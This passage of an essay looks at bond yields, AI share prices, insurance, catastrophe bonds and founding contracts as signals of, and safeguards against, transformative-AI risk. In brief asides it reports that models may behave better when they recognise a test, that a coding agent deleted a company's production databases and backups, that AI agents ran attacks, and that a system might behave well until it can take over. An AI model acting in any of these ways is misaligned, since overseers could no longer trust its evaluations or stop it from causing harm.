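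A lot has changed since 2022 that could have raised the thirty-year yield. If the only change were in investors' fear that the money would be worthless to them when it arrived, the rise would mean that they now saw about a 37% chance of that. American consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its interest rate in December. That helps explain high yields on short-term bonds, but it is a weaker explanation for distant years. The ten- and thirty-year yields together imply that buyers wanted about 3.4% a year for years 11 to 30.

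Heavy borrowing is a more likely explanation for high bond yields in those years. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade as both AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* attributes more of the rise to technology companies, and warns that their borrowing adds to the difficulties of the US government, which already has large debts.

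In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin saw no sign that bond investors expected growth of 30% in the next ten years, or perhaps even twenty. He said growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. The thirty-year real yield was 2.75% at the time, which he called the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing for data centres, such as a Meta bond of about $27 billion, was probably adding to it.

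Even if data-centre borrowing explains much of the increase, it is better evidence of what the companies expect than of what bond buyers expect. Executives borrow when they expect AI to earn more than the interest. This borrowing raises rates whether or not they are right, and it has nothing to do with extinction. The higher yields therefore weaken the 2023 inference a little, because they are more compatible with a belief in transformative AI than lower yields were, but they don't show that investors hold that belief.

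### Treasury yields around AI releases

Too many things move yields over four years for anyone to isolate the effect of AI. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to get around this by looking only at the weeks around major AI releases. They took 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a major model, and compared yields on US Treasury bonds 15 trading days before each release with yields up to 15 trading days after it.

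On average, yields fell by more than 12 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The decline began about seven trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model, and lasted at least three weeks after it. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. For twenty-year bonds, only about 2% of the random sets gave such an extreme result.

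Yields moved by ordinary amounts around the releases but tended to move in the same direction. This surprised the researchers, who expected that if the releases contained important news, yields would move more than usual, up after some releases and down after others. The effect was not statistically significant when they looked at only five trading days on either side of the release.

They then used a version of the interest-rate equation to estimate how investors' beliefs must have changed. They define "doom" as human extinction and "bliss" as growth so fast that it ends scarcity. If investors' expectations of ordinary growth stayed the same, the average release lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.132 percentage points. If that estimate stayed the same, investors must have cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.132 percentage points divided by γ, or 0.066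 points when γ is 2. Various combinations of the two changes would fit equally well.

Bond prices can give only a single combined figure for extinction and extreme abundance, because both outcomes affect the price in the same way. An extra euro is worth nothing to a bondholder who is dead or who already has everything. An investor who comes to think extinction is 1% more likely will therefore cut the price they offer by exactly as much as one who comes to think extreme abundance is 1% more likely. This seriously limits the use of bonds to measure fear of AI, and better data on yields wouldn't solve the problem.

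Andrews and Farboodi later renamed the paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, leaves DeepSeek out of the main sample, and follows yields for six weeks on either side of each release. Yields now fall by an average of a little over 10 basis points at some maturities, which implies a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly probability of doom or bliss, or of 0.049 points in expected growth when γ is 2. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall is statistically significant over three weeks on either side but not over six. A stricter test, which allows for one laboratory's release prompting another's, gives weaker results. The pattern is probably real, though 30 dates is a small sample.

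The new version also tests whether changing beliefs about doom and bliss could fully explain how bond prices moved around the releases. If an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one mature on the same day, either event would make both worthless to their owners. A change in the probability of either event should therefore move both prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

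The implied changes in belief are hard to take literally. Over 30 releases, they add up to a fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly probability of doom or bliss. Investors would have had to start with a probability at least that high, or about a one-in-four chance per decade. Under the standard equation, yields in 2022 were too low to be consistent with such a belief. The ten-year real yield was also slightly higher in November 2025 than at the end of 2022, so yields must have regained at other times whatever they lost around releases. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

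### Why good news about AI might lower rates

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward or pushed back their predicted date for general AI around each release. Users brought it forward around 17 releases and pushed it back around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, when AI seemed to be progressing faster than people had thought. This is the most puzzling result, because if faster progress means faster growth, the equation implies that yields should have risen.

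The economist Caleb Maresca explains how AI could raise growth but lower safe interest rates in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, if the gains from AI go mostly to people who own risky assets, those who rely on wages and safe bonds may end up poorer even as the economy booms. They respond by saving more, which lowers the safe interest rate. In Maresca's main example, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe rate falls almost to zero.

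Chow and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They replied that rich investors matter most in setting prices because they have most of the money, and that the whole economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The disagreement is therefore largely about who sets the price of safe bonds. Rates should rise if it is people who expect AI to make them rich, but can fall if it is people who fear losing their jobs to AI.

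Maresca has also argued that interest rates would rise. His other paper, as the financial newsletter Blockworks explains, assumes that once AI does most of the work, people will earn money only by owning some of the AI. Wealth held at that moment would buy a lasting share of economic power, so people would race to invest beforehand, and nobody would lend at low rates when they could invest instead. In this model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. The two papers reach opposite conclusions, but both models are reasonable, and they show how much the prediction depends on what people think their money will get them after AI arrives.

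Other explanations do not involve inequality. Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise US tax revenue and make government debt safer, so buyers would accept a lower yield. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from one of the largest bond managers, combines this idea with extra saving by worried households and concludes that AI could be good for bonds over the next few years even if it raises growth later. Andrews and Farboodi found some evidence against the debt explanation. The price of insurance against a US default should fall if the debt becomes safer, but it showed no clear pattern around the releases.

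Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This might fit Maresca's account of falling rates if investors think open models spread the gains more widely, but that is a guess.

None of these theories explains why yields fell on good news about AI but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases weren't really bad. Even around those releases, forecasters on a different Metaculus question became slightly more confident on average that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040.

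### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Suppose a share in the whole economy pays €1 next year and the payment then grows at the rate g forever. Ignoring any reward for risk, the share is worth €1/(r − g). With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, it is worth €100 whether growth is 2% or 30%, because the higher interest rate exactly cancels the higher profits. With γ at 2, its value falls from €33 to about €3 when growth rises from 2% to 30%. With γ at 1, a 1% yearly chance of extinction cuts its value from €100 to €50. A share price can therefore fall because people expect either disaster or very fast growth, which is why Chow and colleagues prefer bonds.

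Shares in AI companies are a narrower bet, because these companies can prosper without transforming the economy. At twenty times yearly profits, Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion requires profits of $75 billion a year, roughly a quarter of one per cent of American GDP. That valuation is therefore consistent with bond buyers expecting ordinary growth.

High prices for AI shares may reflect people's fear of losing their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) treats the shares as insurance against that loss. Its model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% richer but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption then falls by a quarter, while AI companies' dividends more than triple and other companies' rise by only a fifth.

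Chen assumes risk aversion of 4, which makes an extra euro worth about three times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. Because the AI dividend has also tripled, it is worth about ten times as much to the household as an ordinary year's dividend. A 1% chance of such an event therefore raises the value of next year's AI dividend by about 9%, and the same chance recurs every year. As a result, AI shares are worth 26.5 times their yearly dividend, while other shares are worth only 13.3 times theirs. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, there is almost no gap between the two.

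Extinction risk makes AI shares less valuable as insurance because no investors would survive to collect the payout. If a singularity has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares is 1.7 times that of other shares, instead of twice. Investors should pay more for AI shares if they fear losing their jobs and less if they fear dying, which is another reason it can be hard to infer their fears from a high share price.

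Much of the premium exists because ordinary households can't buy the stakes held by founders and early investors, which would protect them better. Anthropic's listing changed this only slightly, because so little of the company was for sale. The bigger weakness is that Chen has no evidence that people buy AI shares as insurance. Buyers who expect large profits would also push prices up. The model shows that today's valuations are compatible with widespread fear of AI, but it doesn't show that fear produced them.

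There is also some reason for caution about the paper itself, because Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of it. In a preface written without them, Chen describes the process and admits that the paper's third formal result is wrong as stated. The result is that households may want to block AI development that would benefit society as a whole, but this holds only without extinction risk, and the agents assigned to look for errors missed the problem. They also overlooked relevant research, including Andrews and Farboodi's, and made minor mistakes such as setting consumption after extinction to zero when it should be undefined. An early draft contained a chart based on invented data, which was caught in a later round of checks. The calculation of share prices doesn't depend on the faulty result, so the error doesn't undermine the main argument.

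### Whether bond investors could be wrong

Chow and colleagues' argument about timing also depends on bond investors being good at judging AI. They rely on the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is publicly known because anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it. They estimated in 2023 that if investors were badly underestimating AI, the potential profit in the US Treasury market alone was easily $1 trillion. Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years therefore has to explain why so few professional investors have made that trade.

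Betting against bond prices is less attractive than it sounds. A fund manager who bets on a change in the 2030s could lose clients long before the bet pays off. Investors who expect extinction have even less reason to make such a bet, since they couldn't collect. Bond yields are therefore better evidence of what investors expect about growth than about extinction, and about the next few years than about the 2040s.

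An episode in February 2026 also raises doubts about how calmly investors process ideas about AI. The research firm Citrini published a fictional memo from June 2028 in which AI replaces office workers and consumer spending collapses. Share prices dropped soon afterwards, and some people blamed the memo. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though he didn't find the memo's economics coherent. If he is right on both points, investors reacted to a vivid but unsound story that contained no new facts, which shouldn't happen in an efficient market.

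Anyone who followed the 2023 advice to bet on higher real rates has done well so far. A thirty-year inflation-linked bond bought at the end of 2022 that paid out only at maturity would have lost nearly 30% of its value after inflation by late November 2026, and a bet against it would have gained about as much before costs. But the bet would have paid the same if central banks and government borrowing had caused the entire rise in yields.

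## Whether insurers and bond markets can carry the risk

The price of insurance against an AI catastrophe would be a much clearer estimate of the danger than government bond yields, because yields reflect both hopes and fears about AI, while insurers pay out only when something goes wrong. Hardly any such insurance exists, mostly because insurers lack the information they need to sell it.

### What makes a risk insurable

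Underwriting means deciding which risks to accept, at what price and on what terms. An underwriter needs to know roughly how often losses happen. Most customers must also avoid a loss in any one year, and there must be some limit on the largest possible payout.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses scattered across a country. Each is worth €200,000 and has a 0.2% chance of burning down in a year. The insurer can expect about 20 fires a year, costing €4 million in total, or €400 per house. A year with more than 35 fires will happen less than once in a thousand years, so the insurer can charge €500 per house and keep a few million euros in reserve.

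Now suppose it covers 10,000 companies that all use the same AI model. Each again has a 0.2% chance of losing €200,000, but a fault in the model would hit all of them at once. The average loss is still €400 per company, but the insurer would face a single €2 billion bill about once in 500 years and must have that money ready. If the investors who provide it want 6% a year more than safe bonds pay, this adds €12,000 to every premium, and few companies would pay €12,400 a year for €200,000 of cover.

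Past losses are a poor guide to extreme AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurers QBE and Generali, says that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, claims records from two years ago describe agents that could only complete tasks one sixty-fourth as long as today's agents can. The lack of disasters so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in six every year, there would be a 48% chance of four years passing without one.

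Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on tests of AI systems instead, as cyber insurers can use the results of simulated attacks. Testing should work fairly well for an agent that processes invoices, because a tester can run it thousands of times and count the errors. Testing is much less reliable for rare, extreme behaviour, especially since, as Anthropic warned its investors, models may behave better when they recognise a test.

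The losses are also closely linked. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to the same report. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* that the industry could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by a single provider's error. Attacks by AI agents can also cause linked losses. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, describe a ransomware attack in which, according to the security firm Sysdig, an agent took more than 600 actions without human direction. It got in through a known flaw and a password that nobody had changed. Many other systems have the same weaknesses, and an agent can attack thousands of them cheaply at once.

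The amount insurers can pay may be the hardest limit to get around. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover on the commercial market. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover hurricanes and car crashes. The 2026 report classes losses above $50 billion as almost uninsurable for private companies. It also warns that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost GDP if insurers then withdrew cover, as they did with terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

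Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. That is a reason to be careful with the report's forecasts of demand, but its argument about linked losses doesn't depend on them.

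Extinction fails every condition, and as the financial columnist Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, points out, it would leave nobody to sue.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that it falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. Its form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to product liability policies.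 The insurer WR Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

State regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, so these figures overstate the retreat. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its own, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

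The exclusions are mostly a response to ordinary lawsuits, such as one in which a solar company is seeking at least $110 million from Google over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. The exclusions change little for catastrophes, which insurers had largely excluded already. Trout finds it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A company whose AI shut down a power grid would therefore probably have had no cover for the damage even before 2026.

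Frontier AI companies can't buy nearly as much cover as they want. OpenAI had insured itself against new AI risks for up to $300 million, according to Carrier Management (2025), although another person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single settlement. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic's prospectus makes a similar point, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

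OpenAI has considered setting up a "captive", an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can make sure that money is set aside, but OpenAI would fund it with its investors' money, so they would bear the loss just as they would without insurance.

Cyber insurers did not rush to exclude break-ins by AI agents after the incidents in the summer of 2026. In August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that they were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied. QBE's head of cyber insurance called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Insurers may have been calm partly because nobody had reported any damage from the incidents.

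Clearer policy wording does not settle every case. Most cyber policies are written for attacks by an intruder, but an AI agent can do damage with access that its owner gave it. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds. There was no attacker, so arguably nothing would trigger such a policy. Limits for AI claims can also be much lower than the overall limit, for example $500,000 in a $5 million programme.

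Some cyber insurers exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at once, and Reuters reports that others are discussing such exclusions. Cyber cover is therefore shrinking for the events that most resemble a catastrophe, even as it becomes clearer for single accidents. Cyber insurers worldwide collected nearly $15 billion in premiums in 2025, so even without those exclusions, a $100 billion loss would use up more than six years of premiums.

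### A catastrophe bond for AI

Investors in capital markets have far more money than insurers, and they already cover some hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil propose such bonds for AI risk in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

Suppose an AI company wants €100 million of cover. It sets up a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, and investors buy €100 million of bonds from it. The vehicle keeps the money in safe assets as collateral. Every year the company pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe of the defined kind happens before the bonds mature, the investors get their €100 million back. If one does, some or all of the collateral pays for the damage and the investors lose that amount. Because the money is set aside from the start, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer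 staying solvent.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year, and add four to six times that amount to compensate them for taking a poorly understood risk. This gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. They also assume that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would each pay about $10 million a year. The total of $50 million would support about $357 million of collateral at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%. They round this to $350–500 million and think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

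The 2% expected loss is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 4%, with the same multiples, the coupon would be 20–28%, and $50 million would support only about $180–250 million of bonds. Even under the original assumptions, the bonds would cover very little of a large disaster.

| Loss | Size | Share covered by $500 million | Share covered by $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion | 33% | All of it |
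| The most that one company can insure commercially, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 2.5% | 25% |
| Direct damage in the scenario of Trout and colleagues | $100 billion | 0.5% | 5% |

The largest companies hardly need bonds to find $500 million, since Anthropic raised more than 160 times that amount in its share sale. The bonds would be more useful for rewarding safety. Reti and Weil want independent assessors to rate each company on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", similar to a credit rating. A company with a poor score would pay a higher coupon. The assessors would draw on tests by groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and companies would have to allow outside audits.

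If a poor score raised the coupon on a €100 million bond from 10% to 14%, the company would pay an extra €4 million a year, a negligible amount for a company worth over a trillion. On €20 billion of cover, the same increase would cost €800 million a year, which might well change when the company decides to release a model. No company is likely to buy that much cover voluntarily at such prices, so the incentive probably depends on a legal requirement. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a licence, as they do for nuclear plants.

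Defining the event that makes the bond pay is also hard. If it pays when a court awards damages, the payment will match the harm, but victims may wait years. A "parametric" trigger pays when a measurable event happens, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. This is faster but can misfire. The Hugging Face break-in might have met such a definition and cost investors everything, although it caused no reported damage. A bond can also pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. Nobody then has to prove which company was at fault, but a careful company's bond could pay out because of a reckless rival, which reduces the reward for being careful. Reti and Weil think a combination may work best at first, in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

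A related design, the AI risk bond, lets each developer write its own definition of the harm. Its supporters expect investors to demand more interest when the definition is weak. That seems right for a vague definition, since investors dislike uncertainty. But if the definition is so narrow that the bond almost never pays out to victims, investors will accept less interest and the victims will go without compensation.

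Investors like hurricane bonds largely because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. But an AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall, so investors would lose on the bond just when they were losing elsewhere, and they would want a higher coupon to compensate. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset the loss by betting against technology shares. As discussed in the argument over shorting the market, such a bet can lose a lot of money while the AI boom continues.

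A catastrophe bond cannot pay out after extinction. Extinction would also make investors' other assets worthless, so the coupon would reflect only the risk of smaller disasters. Reti and Weil argue that the incentives to prevent smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible where the same precaution, such as secure containment, prevents both, but less so for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, because it would cause no smaller disasters for investors to worry about.

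They also say that a failure to sell the bonds might mean the danger is greater than companies or regulators assume. It might equally mean that investors couldn't understand the trigger.

### What governments could cover

The usual precedent for public cover is nuclear power. Artzt and deVadoss recount that no insurer in the 1950s would accept unlimited liability for a nuclear accident, so the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

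If the same amounts applied to an AI disaster that cost $100 billion, the government would pay about $86.5 billion. The industry's layer may still be valuable, because every company would have to contribute after a rival's accident, so each would have a reason to watch the others. Five frontier companies sharing $13 billion would owe $2.6 billion each, which could get their attention when a $10 million premium wouldn't.

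*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) divides the layers differently, proposing mandatory private liability insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for extreme losses. The proposal borrows from schemes for terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice as well as nuclear power. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop but introduce it in stages, starting with a database of AI incidents that insurers can use to set prices.

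A public guarantee can encourage recklessness if companies get it for free. Trout and colleagues call the US terrorism insurance programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will pay. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government modest net revenue. Trout and colleagues would have the state ask AI companies for something in return for cover, such as premiums, security requirements or more openness. Without a scheme, the government would probably still pay for much of a disaster, having received nothing beforehand.

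Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the state insure developers directly and charge them according to the danger. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run. For example, if experts thought a run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million. The government would estimate the damage and take the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

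Developers have a reason to give low estimates, and other experts may not think hard about theirs. Trout therefore suggests the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose respondents are asked whether the chance of a disaster is above 1%. They predict that 15% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. In simplified form, each "yes" scores the logarithm of 0.30 ÷ 0.15, about 0.69, and each "no" scores the logarithm of 0.70 ÷ 0.85, about −0.19. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who believes "yes" will expect the group to underestimate how many agree. If they also expect most others to answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same. To deal with developers' conflict of interest, the government could ignore a developer's estimates when setting that developer's fee, and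 make sure that most respondents are independent.

The fees would help pay for safety research, with larger top-ups for projects that several developers support. Under the proposed formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four companies give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the fund adds $12 million. If one company gives the whole $4 million, the fund adds nothing.

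As Trout acknowledges, a government couldn't pay anyone after extinction either. But it would collect the fee before the disaster, so the fee can still discourage dangerous training runs. If no compensation ever follows, the fee is effectively a tax. It still has a clear advantage over a catastrophe bond, because the bond's investors would leave extinction out of the price.

The method rewards honest answers, but an honest answer can still be badly wrong. At the €2 million per life used earlier, extinction would cost €16 quadrillion, so the fee would be €16 million if experts put the chance at one in a billion and €16 billion if they put it at one in a million. The surveys of AI risk showed that a change of wording can shift people's estimates by more than this factor of a thousand. A government could probably defend a fee for a bounded disaster much more easily than one for extinction.

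### Whether insurance makes companies safer

Many of these proposals assume that insurers act as private regulators. Whether they do depends on what they can observe about the companies they insure. Suppose an AI company worth €10 billion might cause an accident that costs other people €15 billion. The company could lower the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1% by spending €120 million a year. This would reduce the expected harm to others by €150 million a year, so it is worth doing. But without insurance, the company can lose at most €10 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by only €100 million a year, which is less than it costs, and the company doesn't take it.

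Insurance can make a company more or less careful, depending on whether the insurer can check its precautions. If the company buys full insurance at a fixed price, a precaution saves it nothing, so it has less reason to take one. But if the insurer can check the precaution and lowers the premium by €150 million in return, the company will pay for it.

Alphabet and Microsoft could pay a €15 billion claim themselves, so their bankruptcy isn't the main worry. Trout thinks insurers could correct other problems at frontier companies, such as the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and the temptation to leave safety research to rivals who will share the results.

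The best evidence for this comes from older technologies. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical hazards. Car insurers later funded an institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. The Institute for Law & AI gives one reason this can work. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, which doesn't benefit its owner but does benefit an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood. The insurer has the same incentive as a universal owner, with the advantage that it can write its conditions into a contract.

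Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison for AI. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report*, a comment to the US Treasury by a Washington research group, finds that gaps in cover persist and that underwriting falls short of what policymakers expected. A report covered by Agency Checklists found that the underwriting process helps security chiefs argue for spending within their companies but has not brought meaningful improvement across the economy. Trout and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that insurance against ransomware made the crime more profitable.

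CSIS is more positive, and argues that cyber insurers largely determined what companies did about security because legislation was too slow. But it also says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' claims about their own defences. In the example above, this would mean that the insurer often couldn't tell whether the customer had really spent the €120 million.

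Insurers have begun to ask better questions about AI. After the OpenAI incident, Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* advised them to check whether a named person is responsible for each autonomous system and what stops it from exceeding its permitted access. These questions are useful for a bank or a retailer that uses agents, but an insurer is unlikely to learn from the answers whether a frontier model has dangerous aims, which its own developer may not know.

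Trout accepts that the market won't produce the right kind of insurance by itself, because competing insurers may underprice the risk to win customers or settle for superficial safety checks. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring developers to carry insurance. The requirement would cover only catastrophes, and a company could not meet it with a captive, an insurer it owns alone. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single insurer, called a mutual, and pay for each other's accidents. A mutual would have more expertise and a stronger reason to inspect its members than an outside firm selling $50 million policies. It would still have few losses to learn from, and its owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline.

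Insurance can also discourage people from reporting problems. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability after someone inside the company had reported a safety issue. That would give executives a strong reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to prefer that nobody put them in writing.

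## How contracts and ownership rules provide for superintelligence

Insurance can make a dangerous decision more expensive, but a company's managers still make it. The founders of several AI companies tried to settle some of these decisions in advance by including terms about AGI or humanity's interests when they sold or financed their companies. Most of the early terms have since lapsed or lost much of their force.

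### What DeepMind asked of Google

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis later said that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which would give this board, rather than Google, control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

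Nobody has publicly invoked the AGI term, and Google never published the agreement or the board's membership, so outsiders can't tell how binding the agreement still is. DeepMind's founders apparently thought it wasn't enough, because they spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its own AI research team. Public evidence also casts doubt on whether the military term still restricts Google. About 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 objecting to Google's military contracts, and in 2025 Google dropped its general pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

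The agreement was probably weak from the start, because only Google and DeepMind's founders could enforce it, and after the sale the founders worked for Google.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit but couldn't raise enough in donations to pay for computing. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary. In the investment terms, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

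Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1% of OpenAI's profits. The investor would reach the cap of $1 billion once OpenAI had paid out $100 billion in all. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the investor would get $1 billion instead of $10 billion. Hardly any start-up earns enough to reach such a cap, so the first investors gave up very little unless OpenAI transformed the economy.

A cap can also change which risks investors want a company to take. Suppose OpenAI's managers could choose between a careful plan that was sure to earn $100 billion and a race with a 20% chance of earning $1 trillion and an 80% chance of earning nothing. Without a cap, the same investor would get $1 billion from the careful plan and an average of $2 billion from the race. With the cap, the careful plan would still pay $1 billion, but the race would pay only $200 million on average, so the investor should prefer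 the careful plan. This advantage appears only when the sums are enormous. Below the cap, investors want profits as soon as possible, as they would at any other company.

Press reports in 2023 said that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. In October 2025, before the cap had affected anyone's returns, OpenAI abolished it and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%.

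The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions for this change. The foundation still appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, and a safety committee of the foundation can block a model's release. These conditions are more useful for safety than the profit cap was, because they apply directly to the decision to release a dangerous model and public officials can enforce them. However, they may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

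### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return it received a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, so the board could deny the company's largest investor access to the technology just as it became most valuable.

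The clause was meant to keep one corporation from owning AGI, but OpenAI could also use it to escape its obligations by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would gain by insisting that AGI hadn't arrived. The charter's wording would not have settled the argument, because it is unclear whether, for example, a system that could do nearly all office work but couldn't repair a roof would qualify.

The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to verify than intelligence, but they may not reflect how intelligent a system is. A fairly ordinary chatbot with enough subscribers might pass the test, while a superintelligent system used only for unprofitable science would fail it.

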